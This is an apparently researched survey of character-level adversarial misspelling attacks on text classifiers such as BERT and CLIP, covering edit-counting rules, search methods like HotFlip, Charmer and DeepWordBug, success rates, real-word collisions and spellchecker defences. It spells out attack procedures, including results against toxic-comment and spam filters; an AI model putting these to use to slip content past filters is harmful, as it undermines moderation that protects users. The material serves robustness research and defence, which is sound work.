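The penalty seems to help. When Liu and colleagues removed it in a test on news articles, the average edit distance rose from 17.3 to 26.7, while the model's accuracy under attack barely changed, from 3.2% to 3.0%. Every altered word in their printed examples, including "econ0my", "riigs" and "Fr€nch", is as long as the original.

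### How many forms can a word take?

The rules of Jones and colleagues are precise enough to count the permitted forms of a word. Take a word of $n$ lowercase letters, with $n$ at least 3 and no two neighbouring letters the same. If the first and last letters must stay, $n-2$ inner letters remain. The possible results of at most one edit are:

- The unchanged word, which is 1 form.
- Substitutions. Each of the $n-2$ inner letters can become any of 25 others, which gives $25(n-2)$ forms.
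- Deletions. Removing each inner letter gives a different string, so there are $n-2$ forms.
- Insertions. There are $n-1$ gaps between the first and last letters, and any of 26 letters can go into each. Some results coincide, because adding an "o" before or after the "o" in "movie" gives "moovie" either way. This happens once for each inner letter, so $26(n-1)-(n-2)$ forms remain.
- Swaps. The $n-2$ inner letters form $n-3$ neighbouring pairs, which gives $n-3$ forms.

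The total is

$$1 + 25(n-2) + (n-2) + \big[26(n-1)-(n-2)\big] + (n-3) = 52n - 78 .$$

A three-letter word has 78 forms, a five-letter word 182 and a nine-letter word 390. Each word in "the movie was miserable" may change independently, so the sentence has

$$78 \times 182 \times 78 \times 390 = 431{,}842{,}320$$

forms, exactly the number that Jones and colleagues report. The calculation also confirms that they edit short words, since "the" and "was" contribute 78 forms each. A doubled letter inside a word lowers its total by two, because deleting either copy gives the same string and swapping them changes nothing. "Foolish" therefore has 284 forms instead of 286.

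The same method shows how many edits the boundary-letter rule forbids. Without the rule, an attacker can substitute or delete any of a word's $n$ letters, insert a letter into any of its $n+1$ gaps, and swap any of its $n-1$ adjacent pairs.

| Result | Ends fixed | Ends free | Forms removed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1$ | $1$ | 0 |
| Substitution | $25n-50$ | $25n$ | 50 |
| Deletion | $n-2$ | $n$ | 2 |
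| Insertion | $25n-24$ | $25n+26$ | 50 |
| Swap | $n-3$ | $n-1$ | 2 |
| Total | $52n-78$ | $52n+26$ | 104 |

The rule forbids 104 one-edit misspellings of every word, whatever its length, because it applies only to the word's two ends. That is 57% of the one-edit misspellings of a three-letter word, 36% for five letters and 21% for nine. An attacker who obeys the rule can therefore still use most one-edit misspellings of long words.

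The other rules can make a larger difference when applied to the whole sentence. The counts below include the original sentence and allow at most one edit per word.

| Rules for "the movie was miserable" | Permitted texts |
|---|---|
| Any word, ends free | 4,679,891,216 |
| Any word, ends fixed | 431,842,320 |
| Any word, ends fixed, length unchanged | 9,596,496 |
| At most two words changed, ends fixed | 164,843 |
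| Only words of four or more letters, ends fixed | 70,980 |
| Only one word of four or more letters, ends fixed | 571 |

Fixing the ends divides the total by about 11, while sparing "the" and "was" divides it by 6,084. The minimum-length rule restricts the choice of texts far more in this sentence, although reading experiments support it less. But the damage may not fall by the same factor, because misspelling "the" may have little effect on whether a model labels a review as positive.

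The difference grows with the length of the text. Jones and colleagues estimate that film reviews have 5 million permitted forms on average when an attacker may edit two words, and $10^{97}$ when the attacker may edit all of them. The larger average comes mostly from the longest reviews, since about 42 words with 200 forms each are enough to reach that number.

Restricting substitutions to adjacent keys, as Pruthi and colleagues do, has a smaller effect. If every letter had five neighbours on the keyboard, "miserable" would have 250 forms instead of 390. Insertions produce 201 of the remaining forms, and the restriction doesn't reduce that number because the attacker may still insert any letter.

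An $n$-letter word whose inner letters are all different has $(n-2)!$ inner scrambles, including the original word, where $(n-2)!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n-2$. "Movie" has 6 forms and "miserable" has 5,040, while "the" and "was" cannot change, so the sentence has 30,240 forms. A word has fewer inner scrambles than one-edit forms up to seven letters (120 against 286 at seven letters), and more from eight letters (720 against 338 at eight). Jones and colleagues treat scrambles as a separate attack. Inner scrambles and one-edit forms overlap only in the original word and the swaps of neighbouring inner letters.

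Little of what the rules allow has been tested on readers. "Miserable" has 389 altered forms that are one edit away and keep its first and last letters. Only 6 of them are swaps of neighbouring letters, the edit that caused the 11% slowdown, while 201 are insertions. The closest evidence on insertions comes from a priming experiment that Sakaguchi and colleagues describe, in which "juastice" still helped people recognise "justice".

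## How much damage can an attack do while obeying the rules?

Even a four-word review can have hundreds of millions of permitted misspellings, far too many to test one by one. The damage an attack does therefore depends on how it searches as well as on what the rules allow, and two attacks under the same constraints can have very different success rates if one searches better. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), which tests spam filters for text messages, divides an attack into a goal (such as a wrong label), a set of constraints, and a search method that looks for a text meeting both.

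### Searching within the rules

The most direct method is to try every allowed edit, as Pruthi and colleagues do for single edits. If an attacker may edit only "movie" and "miserable" in "the movie was miserable", and may substitute any letter, there are 570 versions to try. Testing every pair of edits, one in each word, would take another 70,409 runs of the model. Their two-edit search needs at most 389 more, because it keeps the first edit that left the model least confident in the correct label and varies only the second.

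Even if an attacker can make only one edit, checking every possibility can take a lot of computation when the text is long. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives a figure in the tens of thousands for the number of ways to replace a single character in a long text with a large alphabet.

Ebrahimi and colleagues need far fewer runs because HotFlip uses the model's gradients, which an attacker can compute only with full access to the model. Let $J$ be the model's loss, a number that rises as the model moves away from the right answer. The estimated effect of changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ at one position is

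$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}},$$

where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the input values that record whether the position holds $a$ or $b$. One run forwards through the model and one backwards give this estimate for every position and every letter at once. To combine several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts at each step (ten in this case) and extends each of them.

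This approach suits models that read single characters. Jones and colleagues point out that with subword models, different misspellings of a word split into different numbers of tokens, which hinders gradient search. Liu and colleagues later got around this by searching over subword pieces, but most attacks on subword models run the model on many altered texts and compare the results.

Jones and colleagues use a beam search that changes one word at a time and keeps five candidates. Their rules allow an edit in every word, so they try only a few misspellings of each. For words of fewer than five letters, the search samples four permitted misspellings at random. For words of more than five letters, it tries only the deletions of inner letters, which for "miserable" are 7 of the 389 possible misspellings.

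### How Charmer searches

Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, spends its runs on the most promising places in the text. It treats a sentence of $|S|$ characters as having $2|S|+1$ positions: the characters themselves, the gaps between them, and the two ends. Filling a gap is an insertion, replacing a character is a substitution, and emptying its position is a deletion. The attack then repeats four steps:

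1. It puts a test character, a space, at each position in turn and runs the model. If the position already holds a space, it removes the space instead.
2. It keeps the 20 positions where this raised the loss most.
3. At each of these positions it tries every character in the alphabet, as well as a deletion.
4. It keeps the altered sentence with the highest loss. If the model now gives a wrong label, the attack stops. Otherwise it returns to the first step with the altered sentence.

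If $s_j$ is the model's score for label $j$, and $y$ is the correct label, the loss is

$$\ell = \max_{j \neq y} s_j - s_y .$$

The loss is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the attack succeeds once the loss reaches zero. The limit is ten edits for most tasks and twenty for news articles, which are longer.

The film-review sentences in the main test have 214 positions on average, and their alphabet has 55 characters. Trying every character at every position would take about 12,000 runs per edit, while Charmer takes about 1,330. The shortcut could miss a position where a space does little harm but a particular letter does a lot. The success rate with one edit rose with the number of positions kept, but only slightly beyond 20. Choosing positions this way worked much better than choosing them at random.

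Charmer ranks the positions again after each edit, so it can account for how edits interact. But like the two-edit search by Pruthi and colleagues, it never reconsiders an earlier edit.

### One or two edits

The most complete results for attacks that obey the rules are for BERT, a 2018 model far weaker than current language models. As measurements of models, these results are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show how the choice of edits affects an attack.

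Pruthi and colleagues attacked four classifiers that label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Three were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, and differed only in whether their input was words, characters or both. The fourth was BERT, which reads subword tokens. The researchers applied the usual limits on outer letters, short words and stopwords. Each column below is labelled with a model's input, and each cell gives accuracy in percent after one edit and after two.

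| Permitted edit | Words | Words and characters | Characters | Subwords (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 79.2 | 80.5 | 70.3 | 90.3 |
| Swap | 64.3 / 53.6 | 63.9 / 52.3 | 53.6 / 42.9 | 64.1 / 47.4 |
| Deletion | 63.7 / 52.7 | 62.8 / 50.8 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 59.2 / 39.9 |
| Insertion | 60.0 / 43.2 | 57.8 / 39.8 | 33.8 / 14.8 | 46.2 / 26.4 |
| Adjacent-key substitution | 60.2 / 42.4 | 58.4 / 40.8 | 40.8 / 22.0 | 54.3 / 34.9 |
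| Any of the four | 58.6 / 40.2 | 56.6 / 35.6 | 32.6 / 14.0 | 45.8 / 24.6 |

With two edits of any kind, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 24.6%, so the attack succeeded on about 73% of the sentences that BERT had labeled correctly. This is worse than guessing between two labels, which would be right about half the time, although Pruthi and colleagues describe it as a reduction to random guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker searches for an error on each sentence separately.

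They found a similar drop when BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. On 200 examples, accuracy fell from 89% to 60% with one edit and to 31% with two.

### Why insertions and substitutions do more harm

Insertions did the most damage to BERT, followed by substitutions, deletions and swaps. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of choices each type of edit gives the attacker. The word "miserable", for example, allows 201 insertions, about 35 adjacent-key substitutions, 7 deletions and 6 swaps.

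The word-level model is a check on this explanation. It turns nearly every misspelling into the same "unknown" token, so extra choices should help the attacker much less. With one edit, its accuracy was only 4.3 points lower under insertions than under swaps, compared with 17.9 points lower for BERT.

An attacker limited to one swap, the kind of edit tested in the eye-tracking experiments, has a 29% success rate against BERT. The rate is 49% with one insertion, which those experiments did not test, and this is almost the same as with all four edits available.

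### Why subword models were more fragile

BERT was 11 points more accurate than the word-level model before the attack and 13 points less accurate after one edit of any kind. These two models differ in design as well as input, but the character-level and word-level networks share a basic design. One edit succeeded on 54% of correctly labeled sentences against the character-level network, compared with 26% against the word-level one. The network that took in both words and characters was nearly as robust as the word-level one, at 30%.

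Each misspelling gives a subword or character-level model a different input, so the attacker has more options. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes representing tokens by their bytes, notes that substituting one character often breaks a token into several unrelated pieces. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that character-level models are brittle because they assign a vector to every possible string, so vectors for non-words crowd the space between real words.

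Their own attack on this kind of model had almost no readability rules, except that it could not create vocabulary words or change more than 10% of a news article's characters. It succeeded on 98% of the articles using only substitutions.

### An edit in every word

Jones and colleagues kept the boundary-letter rule but allowed one edit in every word. They tested BERT on six tasks. A separate attack scrambled the inner letters of words instead of making single edits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

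| Task | No attack | One edit per word | Inner scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8 | 8.7 | 28.1 |
| Same meaning, news sentences (MRPC) | 87.7 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| Same meaning, Quora questions (QQP) | 91.3 | 17.4 | 33.0 |
| Whether one text implies another (MNLI) | 84.6 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 88.6 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 71.1 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
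| Average | 86.2 | 6.6 | 15.7 |

These averages are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and probably loose ones, because neither attack searched thoroughly. The first tried only deletions in words of more than five letters, and deletions did less damage than insertions in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. The second tried only five random scrambles per word.

Jones and colleagues give "peabreuottin" as a permitted scramble of "perturbation" and say that context normally helps people work out such words. A sentence offers much less context when every long word in it is scrambled like this.

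Attacks appear to succeed much more often when they are allowed more edits. On film reviews, the success rate against BERT was 49% with one edit, 73% with two, and 91% with one edit in every word. The last figure comes from a different trained copy of BERT and from an attack that could also edit short words, so the comparison is rough.

### The same attack with and without the rules

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured more directly how much the rules hinder an attack. They ran Charmer against an undefended BERT on film reviews, first without the Pruthi-Jones constraints and then with them. To measure how similar the original and altered sentences were, they used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector and compared the vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

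| | Without the constraints | With the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 96.65% |
| Average edit distance | 1.47 | 1.86 |
| Average similarity | 0.90 | 0.87 |

BERT labeled about 806 of the 872 test sentences correctly before the attack. When the attacker had to obey the constraints, BERT still labeled about 27 of those correctly, which raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to about 3%. The attacker also needed about a quarter more edits on average. This probably understates the difference, because the average doesn't seem to include the 27 sentences on which the attack failed.

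The constraints rule out the vast majority of altered texts, but the attacker needs only one that works. Most reviews contain several longer words, each with hundreds of permitted forms, so when the constraints block the best misspelling, another usually works.

This is a much smaller effect than the one Morris and colleagues found for synonyms, but the test may understate it. With up to ten edits allowed, an attack can fool BERT on nearly every short review, so the constraints can make little difference. They may matter more under a tighter limit. With one edit and no constraints, Charmer succeeded on 64% of the reviews, while the exhaustive one-edit search by Pruthi and colleagues succeeded on 49%. Their additional rules about stopwords and keyboard keys may explain some of this gap, as may differences between the two copies of BERT.

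Surprisingly, the average similarity between altered and original texts fell slightly under the constraints, which their supporters expect to keep the texts closer. One likely reason is that the attacker needed more edits. Another is that the unconstrained attack mostly inserted punctuation and symbols, as in "for$ce" for "force", which leaves all the original letters in order. The scores also come from a model that may misjudge misspelled words, so a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence of what a person would find easier to read.

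Some unconstrained edits clearly do more damage to meaning. In one printed example, from a task about whether one text implies another, Charmer changed "not" to "Got" in "are not able to be searched". Either the boundary-letter rule or the minimum-length rule would have prevented this. An average over film reviews can hide such cases.

Against undefended BERT on this task, following the constraints prevents few attacks from succeeding, and dropping them does not lower the measured similarity. The constraints make a far larger difference when a spellchecker or word recogniser processes the text before the model does.

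### Rules or search?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared Charmer with earlier attacks on five tasks, using each attack's default settings. Only the attack by Pruthi and colleagues followed the Pruthi-Jones constraints. The table gives success rates against BERT in percent.

| Task | Charmer | Pruthi and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 100.00 | 90.94 | 81.39 | 68.49 |
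| News topics (AG-News) | 98.51 | 90.02 | 60.51 | 50.85 |
| Implication (MNLI) | 100.00 | 57.62 | 84.88 | 85.36 |
| Implication (RTE) | 97.01 | 62.19 | 65.67 | 74.13 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 97.68 | 17.70 | 71.57 | 75.77 |

On film reviews and news, the attack with the strictest rules beat two attacks with looser rules. Its thorough search more than made up for the edits it could not use, but it took about 49 seconds per news article, compared with 9 for Charmer.

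It did worse on the other three tasks, and on question answering it succeeded only 17.70% of the time. The boundary-letter rule may not be the reason, because Jones and colleagues followed it too and reduced BERT's accuracy on the same task to 0.7%. But their attacker could edit short words and stopwords, which may matter in questions, and the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed edits to only one of the two texts in each pair. The low figure could come from either of these differences, so it does not show how much any single rule weakens the attack.

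### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have used other models and rules, and the ones described here do not repeat the comparison of attacks with and without the constraints. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. CLIP classified each text by choosing the category whose picture had the closest vector. One unrestricted Charmer edit cut the accuracy of a standard version from 74.4% to 44.7% on news topics, and from 71.2% to 6.8% on film reviews.

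The film-review result is much worse than BERT's under the same one-edit limit. But CLIP was not trained for this task and classified only 71% of the reviews correctly before the attack, so it probably got many of those right by a narrow margin. For image search, the researchers replaced the usual letter rules with a ban on creating new English words. Under that rule, one edit reduced the share of searches that returned the right image first from 49.1% to 37.3%.

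*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* keeps parts of the older rules. Swaps must leave a word's first and last letters in place and deletions cannot remove the first letter, but insertions can go anywhere. The attack also leaves web links and contact details intact, a constraint that is not on the Pruthi-Jones list. A spam message that gets past the filter is useless to the spammer if its link no longer works.

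*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares two methods of training language models, uses the four edits from Pruthi and colleagues but not their search. It adds typos to a set of texts at five levels of severity and gives every model the same altered texts. This makes the comparison fair and takes little compute, but it can miss errors that a search aimed at one model would find.

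## Can a permitted edit turn one word into another?

Yes, swapping two neighbouring letters turns "form" into "from" and "salt" into "slat", and scrambling the inner letters turns "except" into "expect". All three changes keep the first and last letters and affect words of at least four letters. The result is a real-word error, a misspelling that is itself a dictionary word. None of the five Pruthi-Jones constraints that Abad Rocamora and colleagues list forbids such an error.

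In a commentary for the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, Davis uses "salt" and "slat" to show that readers must rely on more than the outer letters. Davis also cites a 1996 study by S. Andrews as evidence that words are harder to read when swapping their inner letters would produce another word. Warrington and colleagues excluded swaps that produced real words, so their finding of good comprehension doesn't cover these cases.

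### A key for inner scrambles

A simple method finds every pair of words that an inner scramble can turn into each other. Keep a word's first letter, put its inner letters in alphabetical order, and keep its last letter. For a word $w$ with letters $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, this gives the key

$$k(w) = \big[\,c_1,\ \mathrm{sort}(c_2, \dots, c_{n-1}),\ c_n\,\big].$$

"Embedding" becomes "ebddeimng", and so does every inner scramble of it. Two words collide when they have the same key, as in these examples, most of which come from *Typoglycemia under the Hood*:

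| Key | Words |
|---|---|
| form | form, from |
| salt | salt, slat |
| ecepxt | except, expect |
| tehre | there, three |
| radeinrwg | rewarding, redrawing |

Some word recognisers ignore the order of inner letters, so they need context to distinguish words that differ only in that order. People also need context when they read scrambled words. Clive Tooth's sentence about the "sprehas" contains three scrambled words, each with five possible readings on his list, so there are 125 possible sentences. The list includes rare words such as "potins" (copper alloys) and "peltas" (shields).

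### How often do words collide?

In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo applied the key to the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech. They found 1,372 colliding words in 681 groups, nearly all of them pairs. The colliding words make up about 0.12% of the corpus's 1,094,782 different words. They conclude that collisions are relatively rare in English.

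That percentage understates the problem. Sperduti and Moreo split the text at spaces, so their list of over a million "words" must include many names, numbers and other strings that no dictionary contains. If they had compared the 1,372 words with a 50,000-word dictionary, the share could have been as high as 2.7%.

A share of the vocabulary also gives "from" and "sceptre" equal weight, although "from" is far more common. The colliding words appear 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total. The corpus has roughly 100 million words, so about one word in forty of running text has a collision. The colliding words include "from", "there", "three", "could" and "course", and a few very common words account for much of the total.

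Sperduti and Moreo also tried sorting all of a word's letters, including the first and last. The number of colliding words rose about tenfold, to 13,904, and these appear about 36 million times in the corpus. Pairs such as "listen" and "silent" collide only when the outer letters can move. The boundary-letter rule therefore helps preserve meaning as well as reading speed, at least for scrambles. Some of the increase comes from words with fewer than four letters, such as "how" and "who", which inner scrambles cannot change.

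These counts cover only English. Davis suggests that Hebrew may have many more pairs like "salt" and "slat", because its writing usually omits vowels.

### Can context identify the right word?

Sperduti and Moreo then tested whether the rest of a sentence shows which colliding word belongs in it. They took about 2.55 million sentences from the corpus, replaced the colliding word with a blank, and compared the scores BERT gave the candidates. In "I am originally [blank] New York", for example, the candidates were "from" and "form". BERT scored the original word highest 96.58% of the time, without special training for the task.

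BERT easily distinguished common words with different grammatical roles. It chose correctly 99.7% of the time for "form" (against "from") and 99.9% for "cloud" (against "could"). It did much worse when both words fitted the same kind of sentence. It chose correctly only 39.1% of the time for "spectre" (against "sceptre") and 47.5% for "enquire" (against the name "Enrique"), both below the 50% expected from guessing.

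The high average supports the claim that context usually resolves a collision, but it is weaker evidence that context will do so under attack. BERT still chose wrongly in about 87,000 sentences, and an attacker can look for these cases. BERT also saw the rest of every sentence intact, whereas an attacker may alter several words, leaving less context for each.

The blank also marked the missing word for BERT. But someone who reads about the "sceptre" of socialist realism, where the original had "spectre", sees a correctly spelled noun in a suitable place and may not suspect an error.

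### Collisions from other edits

The key identifies only words with the same letters, so the count of 1,372 leaves out every collision that comes from inserting, deleting or substituting a letter. The researchers who tested CLIP, the model that matches images with text, printed several in their 2025 paper. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let an attack make any two edits to an image caption, it produced these real words:

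| Original | Altered | Edit | Do the first and last letters stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear | beer | Substitution | Yes |
| stop | shop | Substitution | Yes |
| bears | beans | Substitution | Yes |
| three | tree | Deletion | Yes |
| bananas | bandanas | Insertion | Yes |
| surf | smurf | Insertion | Yes |
| grass | brass | Substitution | No |
| wave | pave | Substitution | No |

The boundary-letter rule would have prevented only the last two. The other six also satisfy the four-letter minimum, and each takes a single edit.

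Such collisions are common. *A Large List of Confusion Sets for Spellchecking* (Pedler and Mitton, 2010) describes an earlier system by Mays and colleagues that searched a dictionary for words a single-letter edit away from each word in a text. It typically found two to five for each word. Some of these must differ in the first or last letter, so the boundary-letter rule allows fewer. Even so, if a typical word has just one allowed neighbour, these edits create far more collisions than inner scrambles do.

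### Why a dictionary misses these errors

A basic spellchecker doesn't flag "form" in "a letter form my sister", because "form" is in the dictionary. If researchers use such a spellchecker to test an attack, every real-word error passes.

People often misspell a word as another real word. Pedler and Mitton cite an estimate that these real-word errors account for a quarter to a third of all spelling errors, such as "The Wine Bar Company is opening a chain of brassieres." In writing they collected from people with dyslexia, 833 of 2,653 errors (31%) were real words. "Form" for "from" occurred about twenty times and was the second most common confusion, after "there" for "their". Banning real-word errors therefore makes an attack less like ordinary misspelling.

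A spellchecker with a smaller dictionary can catch more typos that turn one word into another. *A note on undetected typing errors* recommends short word lists that suit the topic of the text. A list for a cookery site could include "salt" and leave out "slat", so the spellchecker would flag "slat" if someone typed it for "salt". However, it will also flag correct but unusual words.

Another way is to check words against their context. Pedler and Mitton compiled a list of nearly 6,000 words, each with one to five others that a writer might have meant. When a spellchecker finds a listed word, it can test whether one of the alternatives fits the sentence better. Their automatic search for similar words missed "form" and "from", probably because it treated swaps as unlikely errors, so they added the pair by hand. The way a program counts swaps therefore affects which word pairs it finds, as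 well as which edits an attack's limits allow.

### When the correct label changes

Real-word errors can also make an attack invalid. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "Tom testified against John" contradicts "Tom refused to turn on his friend". If an edit changes the second "Tom" to "Tim", the sentences describe different people and the label should probably be "neutral". A model that changes its answer to "neutral" would then be correct, but its answer would be scored as an error.

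The edit keeps the first and last letters. A four-letter minimum would forbid it, but Jones and colleagues allow changes to short words. Even with that minimum, one substitution could still turn a longer name into another, such as "Marta" into "Maria".

Robust accuracy is defined on the assumption that no permitted edit changes the correct label. If even one permitted edit to an input does change it, a model that answers every text correctly scores 0 on that input. Such cases could partly explain some of the very low scores on inference tasks, although the published averages don't show how many there are.

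The risk of changing a text's meaning grows with the number of edits. For this reason, Nguyen and Chen tested models at several limits, from zero to seven altered words, and warned that labels may have changed unnoticed at the high end. The risk also depends on the task. A long, positive film review will usually stay positive after one word changes, but changing "bear" to "beer" in a request for a picture of a bear changes what the picture should show.

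### The rule against new English words

The most direct solution is to forbid edits that produce another word. HotFlip's ban on vocabulary words was an early version of this rule. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a similar rule for an attack on translation models. The attack swaps inner letters in words of more than three letters and accepts the result only if it is outside the vocabulary. If no swap works, it repeats the word's last letter until the string is no longer a word, so "was" might become "wass".

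A rule against turning one word into another does little to limit attacks on models that read whole words. Morris and colleagues note that early misspelling attacks aimed to produce strings that the model would not recognise but readers would easily correct. The rule matters more for models that read subwords or characters, because a real word with a different meaning can be one of the attacker's most effective choices against them.

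Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs*, studied programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the study found that changing one character could turn one word into another, so that the program drew a different object. The new picture matched the edited description, so it was not evidence of a weakness. Chanakya and colleagues therefore required that an attack introduce no new English words.

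Abad Rocamora and colleagues adopted the rule in their 2025 work on CLIP. Their check counts the English words in the text before and after each one-character edit, using a word list from the software library NLTK, and accepts the edit only if the count falls. It rejects changing "bear" to "beer", which leaves the count unchanged, but accepts changing "bear" to "bexr", which lowers the count by one.

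A check that requires each edit to lower the number of real words would reject a second edit that changes "bexr" to "bxxr", because neither is a word. In practice, this is close to the Pruthi-Jones rule against editing a word twice. But the check would accept deleting the space in "a long", because two words become one, even though "along" is a new word.

The result also depends on the word list. The attack was able to change "grass" to "grads" because the list does not contain "grads". A larger list would make this rule stricter but a spellchecker more lenient, because more misspellings would count as words.

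### What happens when a model trains on real-word errors

The same paper shows that these errors can harm a model during training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed a training method called LEAF to protect CLIP's text encoder, the part that turns text into vectors, against misspellings. For each caption $S_i$, an attack looks for a misspelled version $S_i'$ that moves the encoder's vector far from the original one. Training then pulls the two together:

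$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{S_i'} \big\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_{\theta}(S_i') \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder and $f_\theta$ is the one in training. If $S_i'$ has "beer" where $S_i$ has "bear", the encoder learns to treat the two words as nearly the same. CLIP labels an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a bear", so it will confuse labels more often if their vectors move closer together.

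The researchers trained the encoder with and without the rule against new words. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard collection, and on classifying news by topic when an attacker can make one unrestricted edit. The trained models in the table used LEAF's strongest setting, in which the attack tries 50 positions and then 50 characters for each edit.

| Training | Clean images | News topics under attack |
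|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 44.5 |
| One edit, no rule | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| One edit, no new words | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Two edits, no rule | 53.3 | 67.8 |
| Two edits, no new words | 70.5 | 63.5 |

Unrestricted training with one edit lowered image accuracy by 9.2 points, while the rule reduced the loss to 2.1. With two edits, the loss was 21.4 points without the rule and 4.2 with it. The researchers also found that the text vectors for ten image labels moved closer together as the training attack became stronger, which fits the explanation that the encoder had started to confuse words.

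The rule lowered robustness on news topics by three to four points. The true drop may be smaller, because the test attack could create new words and so matched the unrestricted training more closely.

In the paper's full results, a much weaker training attack also avoids most of the damage. One model trained on two unrestricted edits, with an attack that tried only two positions and two characters for each edit. It scored 73.3% on images and 63.3% on news topics, slightly better on both than the model trained on one edit with the rule. The rule clearly helps when the training attack is strong, but these figures do not show that it balances the two scores better than a weaker attack does.

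Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider the rule necessary for testing image generation, but they left it out when testing text classification.

### The opposite rule

Some researchers want every altered word to be a real word. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) criticises character-level attacks because they produce misspellings that a spellchecker can find and remove before the text reaches the classifier. It favours attacks that replace whole words with other valid words.

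Attacks that replace whole words can look for a replacement with a similar meaning. An attacker who changes one letter has far less choice, because words with similar spellings rarely mean the same thing. Exceptions include "whisky" and "whiskey", which Pedler and Mitton removed from their list as variant spellings, and "waggle" and "wiggle", which they removed as near-synonyms. The words in each pair are one edit apart and have the same first and last letters, so changing one into the other preserves the meaning and passes a dictionary check. There are probably too few such pairs to support a general attack.

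Most letter changes produce non-words. A spellchecker flags these because they are not in its dictionary, but it may not restore the right word. Pedler and Mitton describe an early version of Microsoft Word whose dictionary contained only the hyphenated spelling "co-operation". For "cooperation", it suggested "Cupertino", a city in California. As a result, some official documents contained phrases such as "agreement on bilateral Cupertino".

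## How well do spellcheckers and word recognisers undo misspellings?

Spellcheckers and word recognisers repair most random misspellings, but an attacker who can try many misspellings often finds one that they get wrong. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, a single well-chosen edit fooled BERT on 49% of the film-review sentences it had labeled correctly, compared with 15% when a word recogniser corrected the text first. Noticing a misspelling is usually easier than choosing the intended word, which different correctors do in different ways.

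### How correctors choose a word

A basic spellchecker looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word is missing, the program picks the closest dictionary word within a small edit distance, usually preferring common words. This works for "miserble", which has one obvious neighbour, but less well for "mss", which, as Sakaguchi and colleagues point out, could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". All three are one insertion away, so they have the same edit distance.

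A context-aware spellchecker also uses the surrounding words. In the classic version, called the noisy-channel model, it replaces the typed string $t$ with the word $w$ that gives the highest value of

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \times P(t \mid w).$$

The first factor is how well $w$ fits the sentence, and the second is how likely a writer is to type $t$ when they mean $w$. In "a total mss", context makes "miss" unlikely, but "mess" and "mass" remain possible. The second factor usually reflects ordinary typing errors, which an attacker has no reason to imitate.

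For each position in a sentence, a neural word recogniser assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary and outputs the most probable one, so it doesn't need to compare a string with similarly spelled dictionary words. Researchers train it on sentences they have deliberately corrupted. Because it predicts every word, it can also change words that were spelled correctly.

### Tests of ordinary spellcheckers

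Gao and colleagues tested a basic spellchecker against their own attack, DeepWordBug. This attack needs only the model's outputs. It scores each word by its effect on the prediction and then misspells the highest-scoring words until it reaches the edit limit. One of its scores for the word $x_i$ in a text of $n$ words is

$$\big[F(x_1,\dots,x_i) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\big] + \lambda\,\big[F(x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)\big],$$

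where $F$ is the model's prediction score. The first bracket measures how much the word adds to the text before it, the second how much it adds to the text after it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attack picks the letters to edit at random and ignores the boundary-letter rule, so "the" can become "che".

The target was a word-level network that sorted news texts into four topics, with 88.45% accuracy on unaltered texts. The texts averaged about 41 words, so the attack's total edit distance of 30 allowed a substitution in most words. The researchers then ran the altered texts through autocorrect, a Python spellchecking package.

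| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after autocorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| One swap | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One substitution | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One deletion | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two substitutions | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two deletions | 14.25% | 33.67% |

Insertions were the easiest to repair, probably because all the original letters are still there. A deletion removes information and can leave another valid word, as when "place" becomes "pace". With two deletions per word, accuracy after spellchecking was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

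A similar test used a context-aware spellchecker from Microsoft against TextBugger's attacks on commercial services. Spelling correction lowered TextBugger's success rate from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective, Google's toxic-comment detector. On film reviews, it lowered the rate from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's sentiment service and from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's.

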